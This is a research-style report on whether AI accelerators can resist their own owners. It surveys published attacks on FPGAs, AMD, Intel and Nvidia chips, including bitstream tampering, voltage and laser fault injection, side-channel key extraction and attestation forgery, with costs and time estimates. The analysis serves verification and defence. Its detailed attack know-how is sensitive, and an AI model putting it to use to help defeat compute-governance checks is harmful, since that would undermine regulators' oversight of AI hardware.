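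The researchers also found functions that Xilinx had not documented for users, including a test mode they had read about in a patent. The engine can address 32 registers, but the public documentation covers only 20. Writing certain values to one of the other 12 made the chip unresponsive until somebody switched the power off and on. The H100 also has undocumented registers that the host can read, and similar tests could help show whether any of them affect security.

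### The Zynq-7000's unchecked table

The Zynq-7000 combines an ordinary processor with 7-Series programmable logic. Xilinx had told customers that the chip resisted Starbleed because it authenticates the configuration before use. *Breaking RSA Authentication on Zynq-7000 SoC and Beyond* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2023) showed that an error in Xilinx's start-up software undid this protection.

The chip's boot ROM checks the signature on the first-stage boot loader, the program that then loads and checks everything else. The boot loader relies on a table that lists the other files and states which of them require authentication. Xilinx's boot loader read this table from external memory and saved it. If RSA authentication was on, it read the table again together with its signature and verified the new copy. It then loaded the files using the saved copy, which it had never checked.

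The boot loader can safely read the table twice only if the memory returns the same data both times. An owner could replace the memory with a device that supplies an altered table on the first read and the genuine one on the second. The altered table could direct the boot loader to an unapproved program and mark that program as needing no authentication.

Ravi and colleagues needed a modified boot loader to complete the attack. They first changed the table inside it to imitate such a memory device. They then built a board that switched the chip from one memory card to another between the two readings, but the chip stopped working after the switch. They solved this by adding a step to the boot loader that initialised the second card, which a real attacker could not do because the boot loader is signed. The researchers accept that their equipment is not yet enough for a practical attack, but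 expect specialised hardware to overcome the problem. They are probably right, since the remaining task is to imitate a memory card convincingly, which requires no secret key.

Once the researchers had their own program running on the chip, they used Starbleed to recover the encrypted design. They had to switch the chip off and on again for each 32-bit piece, so they could recover only about one piece per second. They estimate that a 3.85-megabyte design would take 46 days, although at about one piece per second it should take about 11. They think the attack could take only a few hours if the product's maker had left a debugging port open.

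Xilinx published corrected boot software on 25 March 2022, 17 days after the researchers reported the flaw. The new version reads the table only once. Xilinx could fix this flaw because it was in software. The Starbleed flaw remains in the hardware, so every Zynq-7000 still depends on its boot software to prevent attackers from exploiting it. An owner who kept a copy of the old boot loader could also reinstall it unless the product has rollback protection.

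The H100 also loads firmware files from memory that the owner controls. Its internal controller copies each file before verifying it, but to avoid the Zynq-7000's flaw, it must then run that same copy and never fetch any part of the file again.

### Cisco's unprotected root of trust

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to provide secure boot in its routers, switches and firewalls. In the ASR 1001-X router, the module was a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA that supplied the main processor with its earliest start-up code and checked the bootloader, the next program to run. If the check failed, the FPGA reset the processor after about 100 seconds.

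*Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) found that nothing authenticated the bitstream of the FPGA that served as a Cisco router's root of trust. The FPGA loaded its bitstream from a separate memory chip, and a utility in the router's operating system could rewrite that chip without checking who had made the new file. An attacker with full control of the operating system could therefore change the root of trust on which every later check relied.

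Working out an FPGA's complete design from its bitstream is slow and difficult. The researchers avoided this by studying only the pins that connect the FPGA to the rest of the router. Spartan-6 chips have tens of thousands of logic cells but only about 150 to 550 pins. The FPGA could reset the processor only through one of its pins, and the researchers disabled this reset by changing 15 bytes of the bitstream and correcting its checksums. The FPGA could still detect an altered bootloader but could no longer stop the processor from running it. The same change also prevented further bitstream updates through the router's software.

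CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) notes that an attacker needs administrator access to the router. A flaw in the router's web interface could give that access to a remote user who can already log in. The owner of a device normally has such access.

Cisco (2019) promised software updates and offered no workarounds. Ang Cui, one of the researchers, said in a press release quoted by SC Media that a firmware patch would reduce the risk but that a full repair required replacing the chip. His assessment seems correct if the owner is hostile, because a patch can stop the operating system from rewriting the memory, but the owner can still rewrite it with a device attached to the board, and the FPGA cannot detect the change.

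On some H100 boards, a separate security chip similarly checks the GPU's firmware. Cisco's experience suggests that such a chip has to authenticate its own firmware, using code that the owner cannot change. It also suggests that the GPU needs its own check, as the H100 has, because an owner with a soldering iron could cut a reset wire and get the same result as the researchers' 15-byte change.

The 100-second delay on Cisco's router also gave altered software time to run, and the researchers could use that time to study the start-up code. To prevent this, a GPU's security chip should hold the GPU in reset until the check succeeds.

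Cisco's router also could not attest to the integrity of the FPGA's bitstream while the router was in service. A regulator should ask for an attestation of the external chip's firmware, signed with a key that a substitute chip would not have.

FPGAs are attractive for new verification hardware because a designer can build a small number of devices quickly and correct them later. A designer might, for example, use an FPGA to build the "guarantee processor" that Petrie and Aarne propose. In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested the risks of this approach. They loaded OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, onto a 7-Series FPGA and inserted new circuits into the finished bitstream. One circuit let an attacker recover a secret encryption key, and another replaced instructions on their way to OpenTitan's processor. OpenTitan otherwise continued to work. The automated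 part of each change took between 83 seconds and a little over eight minutes.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could already bypass the bitstream's protection, which Starbleed makes realistic for the 7-Series. OpenTitan's public source code also made it easier to find the right signals, though they argue that a closed design would only have slowed them down. They recommend using an FPGA as a root of trust only where bitstream manipulation can be reliably ruled out. That is hard to do when the suspected cheater owns the device. FPGAs are suitable for prototypes of a guarantee processor, but a version that has to resist its owner should use fixed circuits or an FPGA whose configuration engine has been thoroughly and independently tested.

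### How far the comparison extends to AI chips

A chip that loads files from outside always has to read some data, such as the file's length or the signature's location, before it can verify the signature. In each of the three Xilinx cases, the chip gave unverified data too much influence. That data was configuration commands in Starbleed, the instruction to begin the check in JustSTART, and a table of files on the Zynq-7000. An evaluator of an AI chip could list everything that the boot ROM and later loaders read before verification and determine what each item can change. The public accounts of the H100 give the order in which its parts start, but they do not explain how those parts handle a deliberately malformed file.

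A flaw in a GPU's boot ROM would also be as hard to repair as one in an FPGA's configuration engine, because neither can be changed after manufacture. But a flawed generation of AI chips would probably leave service much sooner than FPGAs that stay in equipment for decades, provided that the owner can get replacements and wants them.

Some of the FPGA flaws have causes that a GPU may not share. An FPGA has to load a large design and has little spare room, so Xilinx loaded designs into the fabric before checking them. The largest 7-Series bitstream listed in the Starbleed paper is about 48 megabytes. A GPU has many gigabytes of memory, so it can hold a whole firmware file and verify it before running it. The earliest code may still have to work within a small internal memory, because the main memory is not yet running.

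The 7-Series used secret keys for both encryption and authentication, so an owner who defeated the encryption could also forge configuration files. Nvidia instead signs its firmware with a private key that stays outside the chip. Extracting decrypted firmware from an H100 would help its owner search for flaws, but would not let them sign an altered version.

FPGA makers also have to serve many customers, who load their own keys, choose their own security settings and want to read designs back for debugging. JustSTART affected only customers who had chosen RSA without compulsory encryption. Nvidia controls the firmware and fuses of its own GPUs, so it can remove unsafe options before sale. But a mistake by Nvidia would probably affect every chip of the same model.

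Neither Starbleed nor JustSTART revealed the FPGA's stored AES key, although Starbleed made the FPGA decrypt data with it. Puschner and colleagues recovered a key that the altered OpenTitan design was using, not the one that protects the bitstream. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip could let the owner defeat an offline licence by running firmware without the licence check. Someone hiding a smuggled chip would want to copy its identity into a second device, which the flaw would allow only if the altered firmware could read the device key.

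Most of the evidence comes from one manufacturer, but Ender, Moradi and Paar describe an earlier case, from 2012, in which Skorobogatov and Woods found a way to read protected designs from an FPGA made by Actel. None of the cases shows that any GPU has a comparable flaw. They also do not show how often such flaws occur, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts to break a chip. The JustSTART experiments covered the 7-Series, UltraScale and UltraScale+ but not Versal, AMD's newer family, so they do not indicate whether AMD has avoided these mistakes in later designs.

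A regulator could commission similar tests on an AI chip before relying on it. JustSTART reports an unpatchable flaw found in 17 hours on one development board, without the manufacturer's source code. Such testing is cheap compared with discovering a flaw of this kind after thousands of chips have gone abroad. The manufacturer could make the testing more effective by supplying its design documents and a few chips with the debugging functions left on.

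## Fault injection against correct checks

A signature check can fail even if its design has no flaw, because the design assumes that the processor carries out every instruction. A processor does this reliably only within certain ranges of supply voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. In fault injection, an attacker briefly takes the chip outside those ranges to cause an error at a chosen moment.

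In the earlier toy example, the owner raised a limit in the firmware file. The altered file had the hash 8, while the manufacturer's signature still yielded 5. The chip's decision then takes three steps:

1. Compare the two numbers.
2. If they differ, jump to the code that stops the chip.
3. Otherwise, run the file.

A short drop in voltage slows the transistors, and a signal that arrives too late can make the chip store a wrong value or skip an instruction. If the chip skips the jump in step 2, it continues to step 3 and runs the altered file, even though it calculated the hash and the signature correctly.

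Attackers can also disturb the clock, create an electromagnetic pulse with a small coil above the chip, or fire a laser at the exposed silicon. Voltage faults need the simplest equipment, while electromagnetic pulses and lasers can target a smaller area. Tom's Hardware reports that commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000, but that two hackers planned to publish a design for one that costs about $500.

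Most fault injection attempts have no effect or crash the chip, so the attacker resets it and tries again. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, point out that a fault that works 1 per cent of the time but can be tried hundreds of times a second is more useful than one that works 10 per cent of the time but can be tried only three times a second.

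### AMD's Secure Processor

The Secure Processor is the root of trust in AMD's EPYC processors. Its boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to check the firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) replaced AMD's key with their own, signed their own firmware, and lowered the voltage while the boot ROM was checking the key. When the voltage drop made the boot ROM accept the replacement key, it used that key to correctly verify the signature on their firmware.

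Apart from the server, the attack needed only a microcontroller for about $30 and a programmer for the memory chip for about $12. It worked on all three generations tested, Zen 1 to Zen 3. An automated search produced the first success on each processor in less than six hours. With the best settings, between 0.129 and 0.197 per cent of attempts succeeded, and each attempt took 3.14 seconds. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, although their success rates imply about 27 and 41 minutes. They also note that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so the rates do not give a reliable worst case.

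The altered firmware could decrypt a customer's memory even when the customer's settings prohibited it. Attestation did not reveal the change, because the report measured the customer's virtual machine and not the firmware. The researchers also extracted the private keys that the processors use to sign their reports. On Zen 3, AMD had introduced keys that change with each firmware version, but the researchers could calculate the key for every possible version, so an update would not have stopped them.

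### Nvidia's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip for cars and other embedded systems, includes a small GPU. Its boot ROM contains a hidden loader for Nvidia's own tests, which runs any code it receives after verifying only a simple checksum. Fuses turn this loader off in finished products. Bittner and colleagues used a voltage fault to make the chip act as if the fuses allowed the loader to run. The chip started the loader before any signature check, so a better signature check would not have stopped the attack.

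Bittner and colleagues describe their equipment as cheap and readily available but give no price. They report the time to success instead of a success rate per attempt. The first two successes came after about eight hours. Once they had narrowed the timing, the fault worked within ten seconds, and usually within two. They could then run code with the highest privileges, read the whole boot ROM, and extract keys that decrypt later firmware.

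Nvidia confirmed that the attack affected the X2 and earlier Tegra chips, and said all newer ones had countermeasures. Leaked boot code for a revised version of the X1, the X2's predecessor, includes most of the standard software defences, but the X2 lacks them. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the exact chip model it relies on.

### Repeated faults and stolen secrets

A fault that only gets past a check has to be repeated every time the chip starts. Altered firmware may remain in the board's memory, but the boot ROM will reject it unless the owner injects another fault. A small device attached to the board can do this automatically. Hackers have built such "modchips" for games consoles, including the Nintendo Switch, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says they typically cost less than $100. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their microcontroller would fit inside a standard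 server. An owner who used this method to avoid a licence check would need a device for every chip, and an inspector who opened the servers might find them.

If a fault reveals a secret, the owner can keep using the secret without another fault. The damage depends on how many chips share the secret. Each AMD processor has its own signing key. With one stolen key, the owner could forge reports to any customer who accepts reports from any genuine AMD processor, but could not forge reports for 10,000 chips that a regulator had registered individually.

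The boot ROM of every Tegra X2 contains the same keys. Bittner and colleagues used them to decrypt the next stage of firmware, which would help an attacker look for flaws that affect every X2. If a shared secret also allowed its holder to approve firmware, a successful fault on one chip could let an attacker compromise every chip that shares the secret.

### The time needed for 10,000 chips

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and that each takes 4 seconds, roughly as with AMD's processors. Defeating the check on one chip then takes 4,000 seconds on average, or about 67 minutes. For 10,000 chips, it takes 40 million seconds, or about 11,100 machine-hours. An owner with 100 sets of equipment could finish in less than five days.

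Some chips would take much longer than average. The probability that a chip withstands *n* attempts is 0.999^*n*, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 5 per cent after 3,000. If every chip had its own modchip and all 10,000 started together, about 95 per cent would be ready after 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the last would take about 11 hours on average.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

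| Assumption | Effect for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Each attempt takes one minute, because the server starts slowly | 167,000 machine-hours instead of 11,100 |
| One attempt in 100,000 succeeds | 1.1 million machine-hours |
| The owner must search for new settings on each chip, at six hours per chip | 60,000 extra machine-hours |
| A technician needs two hours to prepare each chip | 20,000 extra hours of skilled work |
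| The owner must repeat the fault every month for three years | 400,000 machine-hours in total, mostly unattended |
| One chip reveals a secret that works on all the others | 67 minutes in total |

The calculation also assumes that every chip is equally vulnerable and that each attempt has the same chance of success. AMD's uneven results cast doubt on the second assumption. Machine time is probably a smaller obstacle than skilled work, because cheap equipment can run day and night in parallel. For a regulator, the most important question is whether one successful attack can reveal a secret that other chips share, because the number of chips would then be almost irrelevant.

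### Defences in the RP2350 challenge

Designers have four main defences against faults. They can repeat a check, so that a single error is not enough to bypass it, or add random delays, so that the attacker cannot predict when the check will happen. They can add sensors that reset the chip when its voltage or clock behaves abnormally. They can also use redundant encoding, which represents "accept" and "reject" as long patterns that differ in many bits, so an error in one bit produces neither.

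Repeating a check would help greatly if each fault were independent. With two checks and a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each, an attacker would need a million attempts on average, or about 46 days per chip at 4 seconds an attempt. But if an attacker who has defeated the first check can defeat the second one time in ten, the average falls to 11 hours. (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes repetition furthest, with thousands of licence checks on each chip.)

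Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, tested such defences in public. Its RP2350, released in August 2024, was one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active protection against faults, according to CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*. It has four voltage sensors and a "redundancy coprocessor", which adds random delays, validates encoded values and checks that the program runs its steps in order.

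Raspberry Pi published the boot code and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so it extended the deadline and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners in January 2025, plus an attack by Hextree, a security company that it had hired. One winning team, from the security company IOActive, read the chip's memory with an ion beam instead of injecting a fault. The other four attacks used faults:

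| Disturbance | What the chip did wrong | Why the defences failed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted power to the memory that holds the security settings | Read a fixed test value in place of the settings, which turned debugging on | The memory kept returning the test value, so the power test passed | Well under $1,000 |
| Drop in supply voltage | Performed a special restart that runs code without checking its signature | The sensors expected a faster clock than the one in use | Described as relatively inexpensive |
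| Laser pulse | Hashed a genuine file and then ran an altered one | The pulse did not trigger the voltage sensors | Under €1,000, with a home-built laser |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Failed to lock part of its secret memory | The pulses affected too small an area for the sensors to notice | Not stated |

Raspberry Pi says the double fault works with "reasonable reliability" but does not give success rates. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023), Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi had already used multiple voltage faults against protections on other Arm-based chips.

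At their highest sensitivity, the sensors detected many voltage faults but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. The chip has only four sensors, so a pulse or laser can act on an area away from all of them. IOActive also found that a developer can watch the sensors' output without triggering a reset. This helps engineers test the chip, but it also helps an attacker learn how to avoid detection. An AI chip manufacturer could keep this function on test chips and permanently disable it on the chips it sells.

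The random delays gave less protection than Raspberry Pi had hoped because Hextree's team could measure them through a side channel, a physical trace of the chip's activity. The redundancy coprocessor could not prevent the attack on the settings memory because the chip reads those settings early in its reset, before running the boot code that uses the coprocessor.

Raspberry Pi had protected the code that received the restart command, but the code that handled it next did not check that the command was valid. Because of how the machine instructions happened to be arranged, a single fault was enough for the attack to succeed. Keysight, which tests chips for such weaknesses, says that even 20 lines of source code often contain about 20 opportunities for a fault that an attacker could use. Designers therefore need to test the machine instructions that the chip will run, since a review of the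 source code may not show what those instructions are.

Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its sensors worked, how hard it is to inject several faults, and how much a laser attack costs. It could offer settings to block two of the four fault attacks on existing chips, but blocking the other two required new silicon. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Security through Transparency* that later revisions, A3 and A4, fixed all four vulnerabilities.

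The defences did make the attacks harder. Marius Muench, one of the winners, described several months of work with many dead ends. According to Muench and colleagues, two of the fault attacks also required irreversible changes to the chip. An owner could do the research once and reuse the method, but would have to modify each chip and would probably ruin some.

### AI accelerators in data centres

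No fault attack on the boot check of a data-centre AI accelerator appears to be public, though it is hard to be sure. The lack of a public attack is only weak evidence that these chips are secure, because few academic researchers can afford to ruin several H100s, and a state that found an attack would have good reason to hide it. Petrie and Aarne, discussing AI accelerators, call voltage faults the most common physical attack on secure boot.

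An AI chip uses so much power that it needs many capacitors, which smooth out short drops in voltage. But the small controller that checks its firmware may have a different power supply from the circuits that do most of the computing, as it did on AMD's EPYC processors. Researchers lowered that controller's voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the motherboard. On the Tegra X2, Bittner and colleagues removed capacitors and worked out which of several supplies fed the boot processor. Placing the regulator inside the AI chip's package would make voltage faults harder to inject but would not stop electromagnetic faults.

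Manufacturers usually mount large processors face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler. An owner who removes the cooler for a laser attack may therefore reach the silicon more easily than on the RP2350, where the attacker had to grind away part of the package. The owner must then keep the chip cool some other way. An AI chip's transistors are much smaller than the RP2350's, so a laser pulse affects more of them at once, which should make it harder to cause a precise error.

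Nvidia has patented a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels consider this promising but warn that some faults could still escape detection. It is unclear whether the H100 uses this circuit. The external security chip on some H100 boards adds little protection against faults, because the owner can replace it.

Designers could also slow an attacker down by making the chip wait after a failed check. A one-minute wait would raise the earlier total from 11,100 to about 178,000 machine-hours. The chip would have to record each attempt before performing the check, because otherwise the owner could avoid the wait by switching the power off and on.

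## Extracting device keys and forging attestation reports

An owner who learns a chip's device key no longer needs the chip to answer the regulator. Suppose the owner has copied chip 4,117's key to an ordinary computer. The computer can generate an attestation key and use the device key to sign a certificate for it. It can then write a report containing the regulator's random number, the chip's identity and the hashes of approved firmware, and sign the report with the new attestation key. The report passes all the verifier's checks, because they show which key signed it but not which machine held the key. Meanwhile, the real chip can run altered firmware or be in another country.

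After extracting a chip's key, the owner can forge any number of reports that appear to come from that chip. Hiding a thousand chips still requires extracting a thousand keys, unless the regulator accepts reports from any genuine chip without checking its identity.

Researchers have extracted keys from FPGAs by measuring their power use and by scanning them with lasers, and from Intel servers by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. Nobody appears to have published an extraction of a data-centre GPU's device key.

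### Power measurements

A chip uses slightly more power when it handles some values than others. Suppose a chip adds a secret digit, which is 1, 2 or 3, to each input it receives, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the sum in binary. An attacker sends the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

- If the secret is 1, the sums are 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 11 and 100 in binary. The power use is low, high, low.
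- If the secret is 2, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the power use is high, low, high.
- If the secret is 3, the sums are 4, 5 and 6, and the power use is low, high, high.

Three measurements therefore reveal the digit. Real measurements are so noisy that an attacker may need thousands, but the method works on one small piece of the key at a time. A 256-bit key consists of 32 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker has to test 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256.

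In 2011, Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues used power analysis to recover all three keys of the decryption engine in the Virtex-II Pro, an older Xilinx FPGA. They needed to record the chip's power use during only one start-up, because the FPGA decrypts its whole bitstream, block after block, with the same keys. The attack required access to the circuit board, equipment to record the power use, and a modest amount of computing. Xilinx had built no protection against power analysis into the engine.

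The newer Zynq UltraScale+ can switch to a new key after a set number of blocks, which limits how many measurements an attacker can make of any one key. Hettwer, Leger and colleagues tested this in 2021 by recording electromagnetic emissions near one of the chip's capacitors and analysing them with neural networks, but they did not recover the whole 256-bit key. An attacker with better measurements might, but this fairly simple change seems to have made the attack much harder than it was in 2011.

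### Lasers

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared laser can reach a chip's transistors from the back. In optical probing, an attacker reads data passing through the chip by measuring the reflected light, which changes slightly with the voltage on a transistor. In 2017, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues used this technique on a Kintex-7 FPGA to read the bitstream after the chip had decrypted it, so they obtained the protected design without extracting the key.

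The optical work, including finding the right circuits, took less than 10 working days. The chip needed no polishing or other preparation. A resolution of about 1 micrometre was enough to attack a 28-nanometre chip, although designers had hoped that small transistors would prevent such attacks.

Thermal laser stimulation warms the transistors with a laser. The heat causes a tiny current that depends on whether a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, so scanning the memory produces an image of the stored bits. In 2018, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read the complete 256-bit AES key of an UltraScale FPGA in a single measurement, and developing the attack took less than seven hours. The key was in the FPGA's battery-powered memory. The rest of the FPGA was off, so its side-channel defences had no effect.

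Both laser studies used the kind of microscope that chip makers use to look for manufacturing faults. These microscopes are expensive, but an attacker can rent time on one. Puschner and colleagues list side-channel measurements and probing among the proven ways to defeat bitstream protection, and say the FPGA industry has struggled for decades to make that protection robust.

These results only partly apply to the H100. Its device key is stored in fuses, so an attacker could not read it with the thermal method that worked on battery-powered memory. But the chip must load the key into ordinary circuits to sign with it, and an attacker might observe it there by optical probing, though the H100's transistors are much smaller than the Kintex-7's.

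Power analysis of the device key would be slow if the H100 uses it only to sign one certificate at each full reset. If an attack needed 100,000 measurements and each reset took a minute, the attack would take about 69 days per chip. The attestation key is more exposed, since it signs a report whenever the owner asks and stays the same until the firmware changes. A designer therefore has to protect both keys against side channels.

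### Predictable encryption in server memory

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and the server's owner can reach the wires connecting the processor to them. Confidential computing encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. On current Intel and AMD servers, this encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address under the same key always has the same encrypted form.

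Suppose a program writes the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn to one address. An owner who knows this sees the encrypted values 83, 17, 52 and 60 on the wires, and now has a dictionary for that address. If the values 52, 17 and 60 appear there later, the owner can tell, without breaking the encryption, that the program has stored 2, 1 and 3.

*TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, used such a dictionary to extract keys from servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The team recorded the memory traffic with an interposer, a device between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

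The interposer could record only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for its confidential computing features. This was only a minor obstacle, because a data-centre owner controls the server's operating system and can therefore control where a program's data go in memory.

Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, and its TDX isolates a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. Reports from both depend on the processor's provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign the reports, much as the H100's device key certifies its attestation key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from a 5th Gen Xeon server that Intel's attestation still rated as fully up to date.

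The memory traffic during one ECDSA signing operation revealed enough about the signature's secret random number to calculate the private key. The researchers could then certify their own keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, including reports for software that ran without isolation.

They also tested the attack on systems in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. The researchers showed that an operator could extract secret settings and profit by trading ahead of other users without detection. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, had given all its validating computers the same master key. An attacker who read one computer's private key from memory traffic could use it to obtain the master key, and with that the secrets of the entire network.

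On AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, while it ran inside an isolated virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key, a standard defence against side channels, but this did not hide the values it wrote to memory. AMD had also added a feature that stops host software from reading encrypted memory, but it has no effect on a probe attached to the wires.

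In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that this key belongs to the Secure Processor inside the chip, whereas Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory. The TEE.fail attack therefore let an owner forge Intel's reports, but on AMD's processors it only let the owner steal secrets from programs.

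### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory came shortly before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, was by largely the same researchers and, like TEE.fail, recorded traffic and built a dictionary. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both earlier attacks apply only to 3rd Gen Xeon servers, while the method now extends to the DDR5 platforms, which are 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers said the move to DDR5 was critical because it made it possible to attack TDX and AMD's newest protections.

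Battering RAM changes the traffic instead of just recording it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the owner can read and alter protected data through the second address. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the team works.

The Leuven researchers had used a similar trick in their 2024 BadRAM attack, which relied on memory modules that misreported their size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a search for duplicate addresses when the server starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that Battering RAM evades this search because its interposer creates the duplicates once the server is running. The Leuven researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

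WireTap and Battering RAM obtain SGX attestation keys in different ways, and Intel accepts that both attacks can expose them. An owner could therefore have forged reports from 3rd Gen Xeon servers too.

### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer's GPU as if it came from their own. They then ran a programming notebook server and a language model chat interface without any isolation, even though both passed Nvidia's confidential computing attestation.

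This was possible because a customer relies on the CPU to learn which GPU is doing the work. Software in the CPU's isolated virtual machine requests the GPU's report, and the customer trusts that software because of the CPU's report. The researchers could forge the CPU's report with a stolen Intel key, so the customer could no longer tell whether the GPU and the virtual machine belonged to the same server.

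SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can extract attestation keys and use them to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The extracted keys were Intel's, not Nvidia's. A GPU in another computer signed its own report with its own key. The table lists this attack separately from the extraction of a GPU's device key.

| What the owner has | What the owner can forge | What the owner still needs | Has anyone shown it publicly? |
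|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel CPU's provisioning key | Any SGX or TDX report in that CPU's name | A real GPU, to supply a GPU report | Yes |
| That key and access to a GPU elsewhere | The appearance that the GPU is in this server and doing this work | A new report from the GPU for every challenge | Yes |
| A data-centre GPU's device key | Any report in that GPU's name | Nothing further from the GPU | Apparently not |

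TEE.fail does little to undermine a regulator's check that a particular chip still exists and runs approved firmware, since the chip itself has to respond. It seriously undermines checks on what the chip is computing or what software runs on its host. The same weakness affects the combined check for newer GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which relies on a TDX report.

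An interposer like the one used in TEE.fail would not fit an H100, because the GPU's memory is inside its package and has no socket. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on Nvidia GPUs that use electromagnetic emissions, shared caches, injected code and weak isolation between users, but do not say that any of them recovered the device key. This gives some reason to think extraction is difficult, though the lack of a public attack is weak evidence, as it is for fault injection.

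### AMD's root secret and an attack by software alone

Shen and Qin extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on Milan, the first generation of EPYC processors with SEV-SNP, without opening the server.

The processor gives each firmware version its own key by repeatedly hashing a root secret stored in its fuses, with more rounds for older versions. Version 13, for example, might use the result after 242 rounds and version 12 the result after 243. Someone with version 13's secret can hash it once more to get version 12's, but an attacker who breaks a flawed version 12 cannot reverse the hash to get version 13's. This works only if the root secret stays hidden.

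Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that AMD had announced in 2021. AMD could not change the boot ROM, and the processor still accepts the old, signed firmware that makes the flaw usable. Shen and Qin then found that AMD had stopped later firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. Write access was enough to recover the secret, which let them sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

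Buhren and Krachenfels needed voltage faults to obtain the same secret, but the new attack requires only full control of the host and its firmware memory, which every data-centre owner has. The owner must repeat the attack on each processor because each has its own secret, but doing this in software costs far less than attaching equipment to thousands of servers.

AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is permanent on Milan, so an owner can reinstall the old firmware and still carry out the attack. A regulator should not accept Milan's reports as evidence when it suspects the owner. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the fuses, which would probably need new silicon. They did not demonstrate the attack on later generations, which also verify the decrypted firmware and so lack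 the flaw that gave Shen and Qin their first access.

The H100 also derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses. Nvidia could tell a regulator whether any firmware, including old signed versions, can write to those fuses.

### Why the vendors call these attacks out of scope

Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It cites a 2021 paper in which it had already described physical attacks as beyond what this memory encryption protects against. The encryption provides limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announces no plans for mitigations, since physical attacks are out of scope for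 SEV-SNP.

This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a secure enclave as separating the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. The customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software but still relies on the company to guard the building, which a large cloud company has good reasons to do.

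In compute verification, the party being verified controls physical security at the data center, so the assumption behind the vendors' position is false. Their statements are useful to a regulator mainly as a warning that Intel and AMD did not design these products for compute verification.

Some blockchain networks had already ignored that warning. Chuang and colleagues note that these networks often let a computer anywhere join if it presents an accepted report. Their operators had argued that physical attacks required expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory, but TEE.fail showed that a hobbyist could defeat these networks. They are probably the closest existing parallel to a regulator that accepts reports from hardware in a suspect's building.

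### Randomised encryption and integrity checks

The direct fix is to change the encryption every time the processor writes data, for instance by including a counter. In the earlier example, the digit 2 would appear as 52 once and as an unrelated value the next time, so the owner could not build a dictionary. The processor also needs to store a check value with each piece of data, so it can detect whether somebody has altered the data or replaced it with an older copy.

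Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs had such protection, but Chuang and colleagues note that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped the protection on servers to support up to a terabyte. The protection's counters and check values take up space and slow the memory down. If every 64 bytes of data needed 16 bytes for them, a terabyte of data would need another 256 gigabytes.

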